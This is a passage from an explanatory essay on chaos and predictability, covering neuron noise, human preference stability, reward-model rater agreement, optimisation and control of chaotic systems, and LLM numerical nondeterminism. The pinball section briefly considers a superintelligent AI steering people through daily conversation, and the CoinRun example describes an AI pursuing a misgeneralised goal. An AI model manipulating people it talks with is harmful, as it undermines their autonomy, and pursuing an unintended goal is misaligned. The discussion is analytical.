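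That result depends on the model neuron. Earlier simulations used a simpler neuron without the instability that starts a real spike, and small errors in those networks shrank even though the firing looked just as irregular. *Structured chaos shapes spike-response noise entropy in balanced neural networks* (2013) finds that the joint variability of many model neurons in a chaotic network is at least ten times lower than it would be if each varied independently, although any two neurons are only weakly correlated.

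Some apparent noise in real neurons may come from things the experimenter didn't control. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, tracked mice as they moved their whiskers against an object. In this layer of the cortex, more than 70 percent of the spikes came within milliseconds of a touch, and the number of spikes per touch often varied as little as is mathematically possible. Some variation is unavoidable because neurons can't fire a fraction of a spike. A neuron that averages 0.3 spikes per touch has a variance of at least 0.21, compared with 0.3 if spikes occurred independently at random.

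### Chaos or noise in a whole brain

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, collects evidence for chaos at larger scales. In one group of guinea pig neurons, uncertainty about the state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. When researchers flashed a light at salamander and human retinas more than 9 times a second, the response repeated only every second flash. Above 12 flashes a second it repeated every fourth flash, and above 15 it stopped repeating. Repeated doubling of the response's period is a well-known route to chaos.

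Studies of the whole brain mostly use the electroencephalogram (EEG), in which each electrode on the scalp picks up the combined activity of millions of neurons. Researchers disagree about whether a normal EEG is chaotic. AI Impacts considers the evidence of chaos much clearer during epileptic seizures, when uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

Noise also drives similar states apart, as in the plankton records, which makes it hard to distinguish from chaos. Toker, Sommer and D'Esposito (2020), in *A simple method for detecting chaos in nature*, developed a test that first scrambles a recording in ways that preserve its main rhythms. If the original is no more orderly than the scrambled versions, the test classifies it as random. Otherwise, it filters out noise and checks for chaos. The test was right about nearly all the systems they tried, but it failed on one random system with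 a nonlinear rule, which it classified correctly in only 3 of 100 trials with 10 percent measurement noise.

Toker and colleagues applied the test to heartbeats, whose irregular timing some researchers had attributed to chaos, and found that the variation was mainly random. They count only a few unambiguous cases of chaos in living things, such as the squid's giant nerve fibre under periodic stimulation. AI Impacts cites seizure studies from 1986 and 1991, before the more noise-resistant methods existed, so these studies seem weaker evidence than it suggests.

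### Heninger's missing middle scale

Heninger is interested in these results because they bear on whether the brain is like a computer, whose memory cells keep the random motion of atoms from affecting the program. If the brain also had an intermediate scale that behaved regularly, we could average over the molecules below it, and any remaining unpredictability would come mainly from outside the person.

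AI Impacts argues that the brain is not inherently regular at any scale. Single neurons, small networks and larger networks all have complicated dynamics that can be periodic or chaotic. If chaos is present at every scale, it can amplify the motion of a few molecules enough to change what a person does. Nobody could then control that person completely, because the corrections would have to reach microscopic places inside the brain faster than the errors grew.

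The argument makes this chain of amplification plausible but doesn't show how often it occurs. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that it is hard to demonstrate, though they think it likely in some part of the brain in some circumstances. Some large-scale quantities can stay predictable even when no scale is regular. Air has chaotic molecules and chaotic winds, but July is still warmer than January in Berlin. Heninger and Johnson also accept that people can predict some human behaviour long in advance.

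Recordings of large brain regions suggest that averaging removes at least some of the complexity. In *Macroscopic resting-state brain dynamics are best described by linear models* (2023), Nozari, Bertolero and colleagues tried to predict the next moment of brain activity in resting people, using brain scans from 700 people and recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of 122 others. Linear models did at least as well as every nonlinear model they tested, including neural networks, and a linear system whose activity stays bounded can't be chaotic. Nozari and colleagues also showed in simulations that averaging over many neurons and over time can hide the nonlinear behaviour of individual cells.

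Good linear predictions don't mean that brain activity is easy to forecast. For the electrode data, predicting no change from one sample to the next already accounted for more than 97 percent of the variance, because the samples were so close together. All the models left some structure in the data unexplained. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical models reveal anatomically reliable attractor landscapes embedded in resting-state brain networks*, reach a different conclusion from similar scans. They find that nonlinear models, some with several stable patterns of activity, describe individual brains better than models of random fluctuation around a single state.

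### Lasting patterns in changing neurons

The brain can produce the same behaviour for years even if a given electrode records different neurons each month. In *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior* (2020), Gallego, Perich and colleagues trained six monkeys to move a handle to one of eight targets and recorded about 100 neurons at a time for up to two years. They reduced each day's motor cortex recordings to ten combinations of neurons that captured much of the activity, then looked for a linear transformation to match one day's combinations to another's.

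In one monkey, the matched activity on different days was 93 percent as similar as activity from two parts of the same day. Without the matching, the figure was 38 percent. Any procedure that searches for the best match will find some similarity. To check for this, Gallego and colleagues also applied the matching to artificial data that kept many features of the real recordings but distorted how the activity unfolded, and those data matched less well.

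Single neurons can also change what they respond to. Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, followed more than 110,000 neurons in six mice that repeatedly walked through the same maze. For a given place in the maze, the correlation between activity in two sessions fell from 0.47 for neighbouring sessions to 0.12 for the most distant ones, up to 47 days apart. Changes in the animals' behaviour didn't explain the decline. But the relationships between the activity patterns for different places stayed much the same, as distances on a map do when someone rotates it.

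Other parts of the brain could keep using such a code if they adjusted as it changed. *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* (Micou and O'Leary, 2026) shows that this is easier when a few cells at a time change abruptly than when all the cells shift slightly. A coarser measurement may not need any adjustment. *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* describes a program that uses the activity of small patches of brain to predict where a monkey intends to move. Without retraining, it still did better than chance after more than 100 days in one monkey and 900 in another.

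Wang's *A week in the life of the human brain* describes 3 to 12 days of continuous recordings from twenty patients as they talked, slept and used their phones. Their brain networks settled into stable states that predicted what they were doing, and moved between these states in short bursts of rapid change that Wang calls chaotic.

Everyday habits are stable as well. In 2010, Chaoming Song and colleagues analysed three months of phone records from 50,000 people. When they guessed that a person was in their usual place for that hour of the week, they were right about 70 percent of the time. They calculated that an ideal method using the order of people's past movements could reach 93 percent.

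### What a preference summarises

A habit may come from a lack of alternatives, so we can predict where people go without knowing what they want. A *preference*, as a macrovariable, summarises a person's tendency to choose one thing over another when both are available. An enormous number of brain states are compatible with preferring coffee to tea. To be useful, the summary should predict the person's choices on other days and in other settings better than the baseline forecast, which here is what people in general choose.

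A common model gives each option a value u for that person and sets the probability of choosing A over B at

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B))).

If the values differ by 3, the person chooses A 95 percent of the time and makes the same choice on two independent occasions 91 percent of the time. If they differ by 1, the person chooses A 73 percent of the time and makes the same choice both times 61 percent of the time. The preference can be equally stable in both cases.

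### How stable are preferences and traits?

Researchers usually measure stability by testing people twice and correlating the scores. The correlation measures *rank-order stability*, meaning whether people keep their positions relative to one another, so it can be perfect even if everyone becomes more cautious with age.

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36. Participants described their attitude to risk and reported how often they smoked, drank or gambled. In behavioural tasks, usually for real money, they chose between lotteries or decided how far to pump up a simulated balloon before it burst. Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor, a single score for what many of the measures had in common. They retested 109 people six months later,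 and *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports a correlation of 0.85 between the general scores from the two sessions.

That score came mainly from people's self-descriptions. These had an average correlation of only 0.06 with the behavioural tasks, and the tasks had an average correlation of only 0.08 with one another. So someone who takes risks with the balloon isn't much more likely than anyone else to choose a risky lottery.

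*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. Its model separates random error from lasting differences and gradual change. In the table, *reliability* is the share of the variation between people that isn't random error.

| Type of measure | Example | Reliability | Average correlation with others of the same type |
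|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | General willingness to take risks | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Frequency | Alcoholic drinks in the past week | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural task | Choices between lotteries | 0.25 | 0.20 |

These averages combine measures with very different reliabilities. Reliability was 0.91 for how much people smoke, which also reflects addiction, and 0.18 for how often they take ethical risks. Longer tests are more reliable because independent errors partly cancel. If ten equivalent tasks each have a reliability of 0.25, their average has a reliability of 10 × 0.25/(1 + 9 × 0.25), or about 0.77.

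Random error can't explain why different types of measure disagree. If a self-description with a reliability of 0.61 and a task with a reliability of 0.25 measured exactly the same trait, their correlation would be √(0.61 × 0.25), or about 0.39. But Bagaïni and colleagues found that correlations between types were around 0.1 or less, and that reliability accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in how well the measures agreed. "Risk preference" therefore seems to be a label for several macrovariables, some of them quite stable.

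Personality is somewhat more stable than self-described risk preference. In 2000, Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio combined 152 long-term studies of personality traits and estimated the correlation between scores about seven years apart. The correlation rose with age, from 0.31 in childhood to 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 around age 30 and 0.74 between ages 50 and 70.

In 2020, Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey examined 183 items on values and political attitudes from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The same people had answered these items three times over four years. If someone changed their mind between the first and second interviews, their third answer should be closer to the second than to the first. If they only wavered, it should be about equally close to both. The results mostly fitted wavering around a settled view. Lasting changes did occur, somewhat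 more often among younger people and on prominent public issues.

### When the question changes the answer

People's preferences can also depend on how the question is asked. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet gave a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. Many people chose the safer bet, but when asked what each bet was worth, they put a higher price on the riskier one. In one experiment, 127 of 173 people did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet.

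Random error would produce reversals in both directions, but most of these went one way. Slovic later suggested that people often construct a preference when they need one, using whatever the question brings to mind. They focus more on the amount of money when setting a price and give more weight to the chance of winning when choosing.

Wording alone can have a similar effect. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72 percent preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. When the same options were described in terms of deaths, 22 percent preferred the certain one. Each wording was given to a different group, so the result shows how wording shifted the distribution of choices, but not which individuals would have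 switched.

A forecaster who knows how the question is worded can still predict such choices quite well. The summary used for the prediction has to include the wording as well as the person, so a single ranking meant to hold for every wording is not enough.

### Predicting individual people

In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams of researchers tried to predict six outcomes in families' lives when the child was 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. Matthew Salganik and colleagues, who reported the results in 2020, gave the teams data on about 4,200 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables from the child's birth to age 9. The best predictions accounted for about 20 percent of the variance in grades and in material hardship, and about 5 percent in the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well.

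AI Impacts notes that chaos limits how well any AI can predict some things. But the challenge doesn't show that the teams were near that limit, since the survey may have missed important facts about the families. In 2024, some of the same researchers published interviews with 40 of the families and traced the poor predictions partly to events and circumstances that the data didn't capture. Life outcomes also depend on employers, landlords and luck, so they can be unpredictable even when the person's preferences are stable.

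Predicting what people will say is easier. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer as that person would. The model matched 69 percent of their answers to the General Social Survey. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 81 percent of their own earlier answers, so the model was 85 percent as accurate as they were. By the same kind of comparison, it scored 80 percent on personality and 66 percent on games played for money.

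Much of this accuracy didn't require knowing the individual. A model given only a person's age, sex, race and political leaning scored 71 percent on the survey by the same measure, compared with 85 percent for one given the interview. If 80 percent of people answer yes to a question, a model that always predicts yes is right 80 percent of the time without using any information about the individual.

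Olivier Toubia and colleagues collected answers to about 500 questions from 2,058 people and built an AI "digital twin" of each person. In tests in 2025, the twins scored about 72 percent on questions they hadn't seen, compared with about 82 percent for the people's own repeated answers. The group then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, in which the correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only about 0.2. The detailed personal data helped somewhat in predicting how people differed, but did little to improve predictions of any one person's exact answers.

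### Why answers change

*Measurement noise* is the best-documented cause. It accounts for about three-quarters of the variation between people in a typical behavioural measure of risk, and it probably explains much of the wavering that Kiley and Vaisey found. It is large even over short periods. In 1994, John Hey and Chris Orme asked 80 people to choose between the same 100 pairs of gambles on two different days, and about a quarter of the choices changed.

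*Dependence on context* appears in the reversals between choosing and pricing, and in the low correlations between types of risk measure. Averaging across people doesn't remove it if everyone gets the same wording. *Real change of mind* appears in long-term data when the correlation between tests falls gradually as the interval between them grows, by more than random error would produce. This change seems to be slow for most traits in middle age and faster in young adults.

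None of these studies can isolate the effect of amplified microscopic uncertainty. When someone chooses a different gamble the second time, the cause could be a few molecules in a neuron, or hunger, boredom or the previous question. To tell these causes apart, an experimenter would have to return the person's brain to almost exactly the same state, in the same surroundings. The rat and mouse experiments show that the cortex can amplify a single spike, so such amplification may well contribute to what researchers record as noise.

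If it does, it probably matters most for choices that are nearly tied. In the choice model, a push that shifts the difference in value from 0.1 to −0.1 changes which option is more likely, while a shift from 3 to 2.8 hardly changes the probabilities. Microscopic noise could therefore make many small decisions unpredictable without affecting strong preferences. A small decision can still have large consequences, as when someone nearly skips the party where they meet their future spouse.

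### What raters' comparisons measure

Developers train many AI systems on human comparisons. They show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and fit a *reward model* that gives each answer a score. They usually fit it using the choice model above, with the scores in place of the values. They then train the AI to produce answers that score highly. The method treats each comparison as evidence of a preference, so all of these causes of instability affect it.

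Raters agree with each other well above chance but far from perfectly. The raters who produced the training data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, according to OpenAI's 2022 paper on the model. Expertise doesn't necessarily raise the figure. In OpenAI's 2025 GDPval test, experienced professionals comparing work from their own fields agreed about 71 percent of the time.

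An agreement rate of 73 percent could arise in very different ways. All raters might have the same leanings, with each picking the more popular answer 84 percent of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). A rater who judged the same pair twice would then agree with their own earlier verdict only 73 percent of the time. Alternatively, every rater might be perfectly consistent, but different raters might want different things. Developers can distinguish these cases only by showing some raters the same pair again, after enough time for them to forget it.

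Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues found in a 2023 review that studies of language technology often report how much raters agree with each other, but rarely how often a rater repeats their own ratings. The closest figures come from other tasks, in which people repeated about 75 percent of their choices between gambles and 81 percent of their survey answers. If people rate AI answers about as consistently, most disagreements between raters come from raters' own inconsistency.

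More raters help with that part of the problem. If each independently picks the more popular answer 84 percent of the time, the majority of five will pick it about 97 percent of the time. But if the raters have lasting differences in preference, the reward model learns a compromise that may suit none of them, so it is worth keeping a record of their disagreement.

Adding raters doesn't cancel an influence that affects them all in the same way. In 2023, Tom Hosking and colleagues found that raters noticed fewer factual errors in answers written in a more assertive style. A reward model trained on such ratings can learn to score assertive answers higher, and more ratings of the same kind would make its scores more precise without removing the bias. The preferences that raters express also depend on the format of the feedback. In 2023, Hritik Bansal and colleagues compared scoring each answer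 separately with choosing between two answers, and found that the preferences implied by the two methods disagreed about 60 percent of the time. The prices people put on bets can disagree with their choices between bets in much the same way.

A reward model can therefore predict raters' clicks accurately but predict poorly what they would choose after checking the facts or using the answer for a week. Developers could measure the difference by asking some of the same raters to choose again after doing either.

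## Agents: predicting the outcome without predicting the path

A preference helps predict a single choice. When someone pursues a goal through many choices, the result is often easier to predict than any single step. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves, but knows who will win.

### Goals as macrovariables

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described this kind of prediction in 1971. We could predict a chess computer's move by calculating what its circuits will do or by studying its program. We could also assume that the computer wants to win and knows the position, and then expect a good move. This third method, which Dennett called the *intentional stance*, requires no knowledge of the circuits or the program. It treats a goal as a macrovariable, since a vast number of circuit states or brain states are compatible with wanting to win.

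In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asks what we can predict if we believe that Garry Kasparov is a better chess player than some ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky would guess either player's next move by looking for the best move on the board, so the belief doesn't change that guess. But it does lead him to expect that the game will probably end in one of the enormous number of positions in which Kasparov has won.

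Chess ratings put numbers on such forecasts. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, a player rated D points above an opponent should score on average

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

This is the choice model from the previous section on a different scale. A rating lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 91 percent, and a lead of 200 gives 76 percent. For equally rated players, the expected score is 50 percent, the same as the baseline forecast for two unknown players. To predict the result, we therefore need to know how strong each player is, not just that both want to win.

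In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict a single turn but confidently expects to arrive, and would expect the same if the trip began in another part of the city. This forecast depends only on the friend's goal and ability to find the way, whereas a forecast that runs the laws of motion forward has to begin from the current state.

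One reader objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable end, the hole at the bottom of the machine, without any intelligence guiding it. But an agent can change its path when something blocks it. A driver who meets a closed road takes another road to the same destination, while a pinball simply comes to rest on the cover if we cover the hole.

### Flint's definition of optimisation

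Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* uses this kind of robustness to define an *optimising system*, which tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. Flint treats the agent and its surroundings as a single system. If someone removes a few walls from a half-built house at night, the builders replace them, and the site ends up with the house in the blueprint. Moving billiard balls are not an optimising system, because shifting one of them by a few inches changes where they all stop.

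A more exact example is a short computer program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly subtracts 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2), which is zero when x² = 2. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 halfway through, the program still ends at 1.414. But the basin has an edge, as Flint says all basins do. A small negative guess leads to −1.414, and a guess above about 22 makes the program overshoot further at every step.

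Flint's definition also includes a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, so it doesn't separate agents from simpler systems. But systems can meet it to different degrees. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over a barrier that would have stopped it, so the system with the robot withstands more kinds of disturbance. Some critics would add that an agent must be able to reach its goal in many environments without knowing which one it will face. This addition seems useful because it excludes the ball but includes the driver.

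### Holding a chaotic system on course

Steering works even when errors grow exponentially. Without control, the doubling map alternates between 1/3 and 2/3 only if it starts at exactly one of those values. A controller can keep it near that cycle by measuring x to within δ at each step and moving x by the measured distance to the target. The measurement error leaves x at most δ from the target, and the map doubles that distance to at most 2δ before the next correction.

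The error therefore never exceeds 2δ. If δ is 0.001, x stays within 0.002 of its target, and no nudge is larger than 0.003. Without the nudges, an error of 0.001 grows to half the range in nine steps. A forecaster who knows the target can predict x a million steps ahead, but can't predict the nudges, because they depend on future measurement errors.

The controller needs a steady supply of information. Each step doubles the range of possible errors, and one bit is enough to halve it again by identifying which half contains the error. For linear systems, the minimum number of bits per step is the sum of log₂|λ| over every direction in which errors grow, where λ is the growth factor per step (*Network entropy and data rates required for networked control*, 2014). If errors double in one direction and triple in another, the controller needs at least log₂2 + log₂3, or about 2.6 bits per step.

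The information a controller needs also depends on its goal. *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer* (Kawan, 2020) shows that for a class of chaotic systems, the minimum is at least the total instability minus the part that never pushes the state out of the target region. By the same reasoning, keeping the doubling map between 0 and 1 takes no information, because it never leaves that range, while keeping it close to the cycle takes one bit per step. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* proves that each bit a controller gathers by measurement lets it remove at most one bit of uncertainty about the system beyond what the best blind controller could remove.

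*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) turned this kind of correction into a practical method. A chaotic attractor typically contains infinitely many repeating orbits like the cycle between 1/3 and 2/3, all of them unstable. The engineer chooses a useful one and waits until the system passes close to it. Each time the system comes round after that, the engineer slightly adjusts some setting, such as a valve, to put the state on a path along which errors shrink. The engineer can work out the adjustments from recordings of the system, without knowing its equations.

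Smaller adjustments mean a longer wait. Ott and colleagues tested the method on the Hénon map, a chaotic rule for two variables in which errors near the chosen orbit almost double at each step. Their formula implies that halving the largest permitted adjustment makes the average wait about 2.3 times as long. Noise can also knock the system off the orbit. It then wanders chaotically until it comes close enough for the controller to return it to the orbit.

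Small adjustments can hold a chaotic system on any of many orbits and switch it from one to another, whereas they would barely change a system with a single stable cycle. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, 2006) lists successful experiments on mechanical systems, lasers, heart tissue and chemical reactions. It also describes how NASA sent an old spacecraft past a comet in 1985 with the little fuel it had left. The spacecraft's motion in the gravity of the Earth and Moon was chaotic, so small, well-timed burns had large effects.

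### The pinball dispute

An essay about pinball (Heninger, 2023) started an argument over whether chaos limits what a very intelligent agent can do. It describes a simplified machine with three round discs of radius R = 2 cm at the corners of a triangle, separated by gaps of L = 5 cm. The ball moves without friction and bounces perfectly, and the player tries to keep it among the discs for as long as possible.

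Suppose two balls approach a disc on parallel paths a tiny distance db apart. They hit the curved edge at slightly different places, where the angle of the surface differs by at least db/R. A bounce doubles that difference, so the balls leave in directions that differ by at least 2db/R. After crossing the gap, they are at least (2L/R)db apart, or five times as far apart as before.

An initial error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball predicted to hit the middle of the next disc would miss it. A launch ten times more precise would add only about 1.4 bounces, and quantum mechanics rules out much greater precision. Heninger concludes that nobody, however intelligent, can keep the ball among the discs for more than 12 bounces, and more generally that "if you cannot predict what will happen, you cannot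 plan a strategy" that works consistently.

Some people are much better at pinball than others. Heninger raises this as a possible objection to the argument but takes it as support, because experts improve by avoiding the chaotic parts of the board. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers.

The writer Gwern Branwen replied that this concedes the main point. The calculation describes a ball that nobody touches, so it doesn't show how many points a player can score. The conclusion about skill would be the same if the calculation had given 120 bounces instead of 12. Gwern claimed that professionals can play for days without losing a ball and are limited mainly by tiredness. Other readers agreed that controlling the ball means keeping it where it is predictable.

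Gwern also argued that speed, accuracy of prediction and strength of intervention can substitute for one another. The hot plasma in an experimental fusion reactor would escape within milliseconds if left alone, but fast, fairly simple controllers can hold it. Some methods don't need measurements. Shaking the pivot of an upside-down pendulum up and down fast enough keeps it upright, because the shaking changes the dynamics so that small errors no longer grow. A pinball player who only wanted a high score could use a magnet, or open the machine and change the display.

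Gwern is right about the inference. Heninger's calculation applies to a player who can't touch the ball after launching it. Suppose instead that a player could correct the ball's path to within 0.1 millimetres at every bounce. Errors grow fivefold per bounce, so the ball would be about half a millimetre off course before each correction, however many times it had bounced. By the rule for linear systems, these corrections would take about 2.3 bits of information per bounce.

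But control works only while the controller stays in contact with the system. If the player with the magnet stops after a correction, the remaining error of 0.1 millimetres grows to exceed the radius of a disc within four bounces. When contact is impossible or too expensive, the forecasting limit matters again. For example, nobody can currently nudge the atmosphere precisely enough to choose the weather three weeks from now.

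Opponents can make corrections too. A small push may have a large effect on a chaotic system if nobody intervenes, but an opponent who reacts quickly can cancel it before it grows. Opponents can also act at random. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move at random will break even on average against any opponent, as long as the choice stays hidden. Engineers at the University of Tokyo built a robot that always wins by watching the human hand with a high-speed camera and reacting before the hand has finished moving. In chess, where each side sees the other's moves, playing at random loses.

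*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) applies the argument to people, whose unpredictability could make them harder to control precisely over the long term, even for a superintelligent AI. The pinball case suggests that the difficulty depends a lot on whether the AI stays in contact with the person. An AI that talks to someone every day can see how they respond and adjust what it says, so it doesn't need a long forecast. If they stop talking to it, its influence may fade, unless it has already changed something lasting, such as a belief or a bank account.

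### Rounding errors in language models

AI systems can also amplify tiny differences. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every possible next token. At a setting called temperature zero, the program always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same request should always produce the same text.

In practice it often doesn't, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order of addition. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives 1.0078, but adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1. The order can change with the type and number of chips, or with how many requests the computer handles at once. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that such differences usually leave the top token unchanged. But if two tokens are almost tied, a rounding error can reverse their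 order, and the rest of the text may differ completely.

In *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026), Islam, Villarreal and colleagues followed these errors through two models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They made tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt and found three regimes. Rounding erased the smallest changes, so the output stayed exactly the same. Slightly larger changes were not rounded away, and the model's layers amplified them by an amount that hardly depended on which numbers had changed. With still larger changes, the real effect of the new input outweighed the rounding errors.

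Most of the tiny steps had no effect, but in Llama an occasional step changed the model's final internal state by more than a million times the step's size. These changes were still small in absolute terms, so they mattered only when the top two tokens had almost equal scores. Islam and colleagues created such a near-tie by altering the prompt "The capital of France is". They tested a grid of points around the altered prompt, 10⁻¹⁰ apart, and the top token differed between neighbouring points about 16 percent of the time.

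Islam and colleagues call this behaviour chaotic, but it doesn't quite fit the definition of chaos used here. A model has a fixed number of layers, so an error can't keep growing within a single step. Between steps, picking a token works a little like error correction in a memory cell. It turns a continuous score into one of a fixed set of values, so rounding errors usually don't affect the text. When an error does change a token, every later step builds on the difference. Islam and colleagues also suggest that rounding errors cause many of the failures in teams of AI agents, but they did not test this.

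### What stays the same across reruns and rewordings

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these errors change a model's behaviour. The study ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One was a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers. In BF16, its wording diverged between setups on more than 90 percent of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500. With 32-bit numbers, this fell to 2.2 percent.

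The model's score varied much less than its wording. In BF16, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 setups was about 1 percentage point on MATH500 and 9 points on AIME'24, a harder test with only 30 problems. If random variation in the model's answers were independent across problems, having 30 problems instead of 500 would make the AIME score about four times as variable (√(500/30)). The rest of the difference is probably because the model was less consistent on the harder problems.

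When Yuan and colleagues let the model choose tokens partly at random, averaging more attempts at each AIME problem made the results vary less between setups. The standard deviation between setups was 1.7 points with 16 attempts per problem and 0.4 points with 64.

A model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by many routes. Even when its score is steady, it may not solve the same problems each time, because gains on some can offset losses on others. Some summary measures do vary. For example, the length of the model's AIME answers typically varied by about 9,000 tokens between setups.

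Rewording a prompt is a bigger change than a rounding error, and it can affect a model's scores as well as its text. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that changing only a prompt's formatting, such as its spacing and punctuation, could shift LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on a task by up to 76 percentage points. Islam and colleagues cite an experiment in which asking a model to play a role turned about 14 percent of its correct answers into wrong ones.

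The evidence on opinions and values is mixed. In 2024, Jared Moore and colleagues asked models value-laden questions in different wordings and languages. The larger models were fairly consistent, though less so on controversial subjects such as euthanasia. That year, Paul Röttger and colleagues gave models a well-known political questionnaire. The models' answers changed when the researchers paraphrased the instructions or let the models answer freely instead of picking an option.

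These models are old, and newer ones may be more consistent. The results still show why researchers studying a model's values should word their questions in many different ways, as with people.

### When the inferred goal is wrong

*Defining optimization* points out that, with hindsight, we could describe any system as having aimed at exactly the outcome it reached. A goal chosen this way predicts nothing new. To test a proposed goal, a forecaster has to state it in advance and then see whether the agent still reaches it when something gets in the way.

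A goal that has predicted an agent's behaviour well can fail to predict it in new conditions. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, so the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the right-hand end predicted the same behaviour. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the AI often ran past it to the end of the level. Watching the AI play one level with the coin moved could distinguish the two goals, which watching any number of training levels could not have done.

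A forecast based on an agent's goal can also fail because the goal changes. If the airline cancels the flight, the friend turns the car round and doesn't arrive at the airport as predicted, despite driving as well as ever. Flint notes that changing a few memory cells can give a robot a new target without making it any worse at reaching targets. Error correction can protect those cells from heat and stray radiation, but if someone deliberately rewrote them, it would preserve the new goal equally well.

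## Mathematical tests for a good summary, and whether different minds share it

"Get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" both fitted everything the CoinRun player did in training, but they made different predictions once the coin moved. Because many summaries can fit the same observations, researchers have looked for mathematical tests that pick out the good ones. One test also gives conditions under which any person or AI that explains the same observations must have the same summary available.

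### Predictive efficiency

Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, start with an observer who can measure certain things and wants to predict them. The observer groups together all histories that give the same probabilities for future measurements. Each group is a *causal state*. The current causal state is the smallest summary of the past that keeps everything useful for predicting those measurements. It also has closure.

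Finding the causal states can mean adding a variable. A piece of iron responds to a magnetic field differently depending on which fields it was in before, so the current field isn't enough for a forecast, but the field and the iron's magnetisation together are. Finding them can also mean removing a distinction. In some liquid crystals, rod-shaped molecules line up, but the two ends of a rod are equivalent, so an observer who records the direction as an arrow can treat opposite arrows as the same. If someone measures the pressure and energy of a litre of gas at fixed temperature only once a year, all the readings belong to one causal state, because none of them helps predict the next.

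Shalizi and Moore conclude that macrostates are partly subjective, because the observer chooses what to measure, and partly objective, because the system's dynamics then determine the causal states.

They also compare variables by *predictive efficiency*, the number of bits the past provides about the future divided by the number of bits needed to specify the causal state. The first number measures the improvement over the baseline forecast. They call a macrovariable *emergent* if it predicts itself more efficiently than the detailed variables it summarises predict themselves. Their example is a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature, pressure and number of atoms, where internal energy is the only macrovariable that still fluctuates.

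| | Bits to specify the state | Bits of new uncertainty per step | Bits that help prediction | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal energy, steps of a millisecond | 33.3 | 4.4 | 28.9 | 0.87 |
| Microstate, steps of a nanosecond | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 3.3 × 10²⁰ | 3.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.5 |

The comparison favours the microstate because it uses nanosecond steps for the microstate and millisecond steps, a million times longer, for the energy. The energy's efficiency would be almost 1 if both used nanosecond steps, and the microstate's would be almost 0 if both used millisecond steps.

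A quantity can be easy to forecast without having high efficiency. Under the adder rule, a bacterium's size at birth provides only about 0.2 bits about its daughter's size (assuming a correlation of ½ and bell-curve variation), but the baseline forecast is already accurate. A regulated quantity can therefore score poorly on this test, while a stretch of DNA with no function scores extremely well.

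### Shortcuts in cellular automata

Some systems seem too complicated to predict from any summary. The simplest cellular automata consist of a row of black and white cells. At each step, a cell's new colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible patterns, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. Stephen Wolfram argued that many of the complicated rules are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that finding the row after a million steps takes about as much work as running all million steps.

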